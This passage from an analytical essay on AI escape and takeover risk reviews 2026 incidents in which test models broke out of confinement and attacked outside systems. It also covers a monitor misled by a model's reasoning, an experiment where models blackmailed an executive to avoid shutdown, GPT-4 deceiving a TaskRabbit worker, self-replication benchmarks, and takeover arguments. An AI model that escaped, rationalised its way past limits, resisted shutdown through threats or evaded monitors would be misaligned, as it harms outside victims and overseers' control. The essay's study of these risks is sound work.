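Anthropic at first mostly blamed the tests, and in July it called the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) The models had been told that they were offline, so Anthropic thought it understandable that they mistook the real internet for a simulation. It also cited the newest model's decision to stop as a reason for "cautious optimism".

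By the end of August, Anthropic was also blaming the models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it suspected them of interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and of being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September it said both were forms of misalignment. It also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

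Most of the evidence for the change concerns Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. The original model had clearly said so about 1% of the time during its run. So Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet but rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

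Anthropic also edited the transcript to make the real internet easier to recognise. This raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5, when about to commit to its plan, said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing its software there, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated place to publish instead. If the model had attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt, the weaker evidence that the target was real should have stopped it more often.

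Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an automatic monitor that reads transcripts after the event and looks for dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic replayed the run to the monitor, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated. When Anthropic hid the explanation and showed only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. As far as anyone knows, Mythos 5 wasn't trying to persuade the monitor. This supports the idea that at least one of the people or systems guarding a confined agent should not see its arguments.

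Poor test design was still responsible for much of the problem. The instructions gave the models false information and didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence doesn't forbid access if the model turns out to have it. It also asks them to check that every exercise can be solved.

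Anthropic's incidents required both an open connection and a model that would use it to attack strangers, so removing either would have prevented them. It makes sense to fix the connection first, because engineers know how to do that and nobody yet knows how to train a model to reliably avoid such attacks. But if a company fixes only the connection and later leaves another one open by mistake, a model could attack again.

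Bad test design explains less of OpenAI's case. The impossible tasks gave the agents a motive, but nobody had left a connection open, and the agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be highly persistent, which is useful for programming but less desirable in a system meant to stay confined.

Commercial pressure may have contributed too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The company chose the version without these exercises because it worried that they made the model lazy, and because its employees found that version much more usable. It now regards leaving the exercises out as a mistake. The choice fits Vinge's 1993 prediction that competition would favour the less restricted machine, although here a single company was choosing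 between two versions of its own model.

### Other cases in 2026

Anthropic had reported an earlier escape in April. Researchers asked a version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to get out of a sandbox and contact the person running the test. It succeeded, and the person found out through an unexpected email. The model also posted details of its escape method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

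On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its hacking tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model influenced the outside world from within its confinement rather than escaping. This was probably the same test in which a model tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. If so, it is the closest of these cases to Yudkowsky's game.

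Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to CNN. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems, also during tests. An evaluator also reported a case involving a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Because the cases involve several developers, they are hard to attribute to one company's practices. They came to light within a few months of one another partly because OpenAI's announcement prompted others to look. There may well be more cases from before July 2026 that nobody has searched for.

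### Whether a model could stay out

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out through computer networks. They didn't need physical strength or superintelligence, and no guard knowingly let them out. They were all trying to finish assigned tasks, and neither company reports a model that was trying to stay free. Anthropic says none of its models tried to copy itself out. When Hugging Face locked out the last of OpenAI's agents, some waited for their access to come back, and one posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. The victims lost data and had to repair their systems, but neither company has reported any injuries.

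To stay free, a model would need a copy of its own files, a computer to run them on and a way to pay for that computer. In late 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported controlled tests in which one openly available model made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials and another did so in nine of ten. The team had put the models on a machine that already held their files, so the models had no barrier to get past.

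In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides self-replication into 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining money, copying a model's files and keeping the copy running. With ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding in 15 of the groups, or nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. In December 2025, the institute reported that two newer models succeeded more than 60% of the time on its self-replication tests, but it thought they would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

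Models have improved a great deal since those tests. In the Mythos 5 case, the model spent about 1,300 of its 1,881 actions trying to open an account with the software repository, the sort of obstacle that had defeated earlier models, and eventually succeeded. It was still a long way from running a copy of itself on a rented computer for months without anyone noticing.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of their training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. If METR is right, the risk may not stay low as the models become more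 capable.

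## How an agent without a body can hurt people

No injuries have been reported from the models that escaped in 2026. An AI agent on the internet can't physically attack anyone, so it has to hurt people indirectly. It could spend money, send commands to machines, get other people to act for it, or talk to someone who then harms himself. Gang leaders order attacks from prison, so an agent may not need to escape before it can hurt people.

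### Persuading, paying and threatening people

In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander gives Hitler as an example of a dangerous talker, who used oratory and people's prejudices "to take over a continent". Alexander suggests treating him as a lower bound on the harm a superintelligent persuader could do.

Hitler's followers did nearly all of the killing, so one person's words can lead to enormous harm. But an economic depression and several hundred thousand brownshirts also helped him. His party never won more than 37% of the vote in a free election, and he became chancellor because conservative politicians thought they could control him. While he was in prison in 1924, his movement split into factions, and he rebuilt it only after the authorities released him early.

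"Lower bound" is also misleading, because Alexander picked the most destructive of a huge number of political speakers. An equally gifted speaker in a contented country might have achieved nothing. A persuasive machine would also need a receptive audience, though it could look for one by talking to millions of people separately, which no orator can do.

An agent can also pay people to act for it, which is simpler than converting them. In early 2023, testers had OpenAI's GPT-4 hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep programs off websites. A human operated TaskRabbit on the model's behalf. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for physical errands. Tens of thousands of people offered their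 services within days, but a Wired reporter who signed up found hardly any real work, and most of the offers he got were publicity for AI companies.

Most people who would deliver a parcel for a stranger would refuse to hurt anyone, but they may not know that they are causing harm. In 2017, two women wiped a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died. Both said they thought they were playing a prank for a television show. Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one and let the other plead guilty to a lesser offence. The men who recruited them met them in person and had someone to supply the poison. An agent that could communicate only through a screen would need more helpers, any of whom might become suspicious.

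An agent could also threaten people. In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which 16 models from several developers each controlled a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more contrived scenario, the executive was trapped in a room and would die unless an emergency alert went out. Most of the models canceled the alert in at least some runs.

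The researchers gave the models a secret, a deadline and few other ways to avoid being shut down, so these rates don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. In a variant where Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it decided it was being tested. The artificial setting may therefore have made blackmail less likely.

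The experiment also ended with the threat, so it measured willingness to blackmail, not whether the blackmail would work. A real executive might confess to his wife, or switch the system off at once because he now knew it was dangerous. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use, according to its account reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). It has since reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and its later models never blackmail anyone in this test. That is good news, but the test is now so famous that newer models may recognise it.

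In a milder case outside the laboratory, an AI agent published a blog post in February 2026 attacking Scott Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run the programming library matplotlib, had rejected the agent's code because the project wanted contributions from people. He wrote publicly about the incident, and the code was not added to the library.

### Money

Alexander's other example is Satoshi Nakamoto, who he says became a billionaire with no resources except the ability to make one post to an internet forum. Nakamoto posted the design for Bitcoin in October 2008 and probably collected about 1.1 million coins. At the peak price of October 2025, they were worth nearly $140 billion.

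Besides posting the idea for Bitcoin online, Nakamoto wrote working software and spent about two years improving it, and Nakamoto's coins were not worth a billion dollars until 2013. Almost none of them have ever moved, so most of this fortune has never bought anything, and selling them all would bring the price down. Thousands of people have since launched currencies that are now worthless, and an agent copying Nakamoto would be more likely to end up like them. Nobody knows who Nakamoto is, so the more useful lesson is that someone can gain an enormous fortune without showing a face, a passport or a bank account.

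AI agents have earned much less. In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800, partly because employees talked Claude into giving discounts. When The Wall Street Journal tried a later version in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give away its stock, and it lost more than $1,000.

In 2024, a chatbot called Truth Terminal briefly had holdings worth more than $1 million. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and a stranger created a cryptocurrency based on its jokes, which the bot promoted. However, its creator, Andy Ayrey, reviewed its posts, and a bot that people find funny may not be able to repeat this success.

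Stealing may be more profitable than trading. In a simulation published in December 2025, AI agents looked for unreported flaws in 2,849 programs that hold cryptocurrency. They found two, which would have let them steal $3,694. The search cost $3,476 with one of the models, so the profit would have been $218. An agent that makes so little from theft isn't much of a threat, but the cost of searching will probably fall as models improve.

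Money doesn't make mass killing easy. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had trained scientists, its own laboratories, and assets that some estimates put near a billion dollars. Its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, far fewer than the cult had hoped.

### Machines on a network

Many of the machines that keep people alive depend on computers that an attacker can reach from another country. Most of the evidence on how such attacks harm people comes from hospitals, because criminals often attack them with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

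It is hard to prove that a cyberattack on a health service killed a particular patient. In September 2020, ransomware disabled computers at a university hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a 78-year-old woman to another city. This delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. Prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide but concluded two months later that they couldn't show the delay had killed her, because she was already so ill. In June 2024, criminals hacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test was one of several contributing factors.

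*Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, provides stronger, statistical evidence. It compared American hospitals hit by ransomware attacks with others that weren't. Normally about three in 100 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, die during a hospital stay. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, about four in 100 died. The researchers looked at patients who had arrived before the attack, so the comparison wasn't skewed by ambulances taking different patients to a hospital once its computers were down. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, though the estimate doesn't identify which patients died because of an attack. It also leaves out younger patients, so the true number of deaths was probably higher.

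People carried out all of these attacks, but AI has begun to help. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms sometimes of more than $500,000. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without anyone ordering them to. Many hospitals have weaker security than technology companies, so similar agents could presumably break into a hospital if they had a reason to.

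Hospitals usually recover within weeks, and staff use pen and paper in the meantime. Alexander imagines a much worse attack, in which a virus gives a superintelligence control of every computer in the world, "including the ones that target nuclear weapons". But governments keep the targeting computers off the internet, and the people who launch the weapons have to believe that an order is real. An agent would therefore have to deceive people as well as break into machines.

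### Words alone

A person can help cause someone's death from miles away using only words. When Michelle Carter was 17, she urged her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself, and he did. A Massachusetts judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict.

Families now accuse chatbots of something similar. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. A chatbot modelled on a television character had allegedly encouraged him. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). With a settlement, no court will decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

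*Raine v. OpenAI*, from August 2025, was the first suit of this kind against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that Matthew and Maria Raine allege ChatGPT isolated their 16-year-old son Adam from his loved ones when he told it about his distress. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT did not cause his death, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that it told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). But a chatbot can give good advice 100 times and still make things worse on the occasions that matter most. If ChatGPT recognised the danger that often, it is also fair to ask why the conversations continued.

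In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The motion for coordination discussed eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). One dispute concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate claims that ChatGPT had made her seem "an enemy that posed an existential threat to his life" (Fortune, 2025). In April, a judge refused to halt a separate federal suit over the two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

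Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. The eight states also cite the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families were still fighting OpenAI in the San Francisco court at the start of December.

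We can't work out how many people chatbots have killed, if any, by counting the lawsuits. About 720,000 people a year die by suicide, or roughly nine in every 100,000. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so at the average rate around 70,000 of them would die this way each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year, but nobody would notice the change in national statistics. The transcripts are better evidence, because they show what the chatbot told each person shortly before the death.

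Nobody has shown that a chatbot in these cases was trying to get anyone killed. More likely, developers had trained it to be agreeable, and it agreed with people who were in despair or deluded. Some of the alleged harm came from bad advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a family's claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive. An agent that wanted to kill a particular person this way would find it harder, since most people aren't vulnerable to it. But it could talk to hundreds of millions of people and look for the ones who are.

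### Whether many copies could defeat everyone

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to overpower humanity. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trained the first AI with human-level abilities could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. The number of copies is

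training operations ÷ (operations per second for each copy × seconds in a year)

If training took 10^30 operations and each copy needed 10^14 operations per second, the computers used for training could run about 320 million copies at once. This estimate is very sensitive to the assumptions. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, they could run only about 3 million. If better methods reduced training to 10^26 operations, there would be about 32,000 copies, unless the developer had other computers to run them on.

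Karnofsky thinks such a population could earn money, recruit human allies and eventually set itself up where people couldn't easily shut it down. But it would have to start on computers its developer controls, and the copies would have to cooperate unnoticed. The agents of July 2026 did cooperate, but many of them stopped at once when something outside cut them off.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have goals that nobody chose and to use the Earth's matter and energy to pursue them, killing people as a side effect. They illustrate this with a story in which an AI called Sable acquires money and human helpers and spreads an engineered disease, but they don't expect events to follow the story. They compare their prediction to one about a chess game against the best program, which we can expect to win even though we can't predict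 its moves.

The comparison with chess is fair if both sides start with similar pieces. A program with only a king will lose to an ordinary club player with a king and queen, however well it plays. An agent without a body also starts with very little, which favours the sceptics, but people, unlike chess pieces, can be persuaded to change sides.

### What extinction would physically require

In a 2025 study, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether AI could kill every human if it tried. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer describes the result in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

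"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a 2025 RAND report, concludes that nuclear war probably wouldn't cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and widely scattered, and some farmland would escape the fallout. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, though very large quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. The report considers engineered pandemics a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, the AI would also have to find the communities that had cut themselves off.

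According to Vermeer, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that cause it, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after the people who supported it had died. He thinks it would fail if it lacked any of these abilities or that aim, but that someone could build an AI that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

RAND's standard for extinction is very demanding. The disease in Vermeer's example would kill more than 8 billion people and still not count. Yudkowsky and Soares would also reject the first requirement, since humans have wiped out many species without aiming to. Vermeer says that none of his scenarios could happen by accident. That is probably true of today's industries, but a machine that rebuilt the planet for its own purposes might kill everyone as a side effect.

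Agents still depend on people to keep their computers running, which protects us for now. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and their chips come from a few extremely complicated factories. If everyone died tomorrow, most of the computers would probably stop within days or weeks. An agent that wanted to keep running would therefore have to keep many people alive and working until robots could replace them. This protection will weaken as people automate power stations and factories. It also doesn't protect us from an agent that rules through people instead of killing them, or from one that doesn't mind being switched off, as seemed to be the case with some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

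A large plan is also hard to hide. If 100 people knew about it and each had a 1% chance of telling someone, it would have about a 37% chance of staying secret. With 1,000 people, the chance would be about 0.004%. But helpers like the women in Kuala Lumpur can't reveal a plan they don't know about, and people may notice a plan without stopping it. Aum Shinrikyo had killed eight people with the same nerve agent nine months before it attacked the subway, and the police still hadn't shut the cult down.

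### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo describes three small groups that defeated much larger societies in the early sixteenth century. He argues that a modest advantage in technology and cunning can sometimes be enough for such a victory.

| Leader | His own soldiers | Opponent | Local allies | Part that disease played |
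|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500, later 1,000 | The Aztec empire | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by the end | Smallpox struck before the final siege |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 | The Inca empire | Some Inca generals | An epidemic and a civil war came before him |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Ports around the Indian Ocean | Several local rulers | None |

The conquistadors were free, armed and strong, so they don't resemble a physically weak agent in most ways. But by the final siege, Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers that gradually become the real rulers.

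Critics replied that disease was the main reason these conquests succeeded. Smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital and left its army "dramatically weakened", according to Macmillan's history textbook *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. The reply to these critics was that disease had no part in Afonso's success, and that in Mexico it arrived after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and also killed Cortés's allies. Even if an epidemic removed 90% of an empire's strength, the reply continued, a force facing odds of 10,000 to one would still face 1,000 to one. That assumes strength falls in proportion to population. An empire that has lost its rulers, commanders and farmers may be unable to organise any defence, so its strength could fall by much more than its population.

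The allies are an even better reason for caution. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of Cortés's troops, had fought the Aztecs for generations and had good reason to use the Spaniards against them. From their point of view, a local coalition defeated an old enemy with some foreign help. But they ended up under Spanish rule. People who used an AI against their rivals could make the same mistake and end up under its control.

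The conquistadors had several failures, although Kokotajlo says they had so few that he wasn't picking only successes. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden in 1513. The three conquests still show that a tiny group can defeat an empire, but we can't use them to estimate how often one would.

### Between some people and everyone

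We can't extrapolate from the documented deaths to human extinction. The hospital attacks killed perhaps 67 Medicare patients in six years, and killing everyone would mean more than 100 million times as many deaths. The people who died in hospitals were already ill, and many of those in the chatbot cases were in despair or deluded. To kill everyone, an agent would also have to kill healthy people in remote places who knew what was happening and were trying to stop it. The task would get harder over time because the people who were easiest to kill would die first.

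Harm between those extremes has already happened without AI. The flu pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people with no intelligence directing it, and Hitler's war killed tens of millions more. An agent would need fewer of the abilities on Vermeer's list to kill that many people than to cause extinction, since it wouldn't have to hunt down survivors or keep its computers running after everyone had died.

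No historical record could contain a case of human extinction, so arguments about it have to rest on the developments that could lead to it. Some of these can be observed in advance. People would know if chip factories and power stations could run for months without staff, and developers can test whether a model can keep itself running on rented computers. It would be much harder to find out whether a model was hiding a plan.
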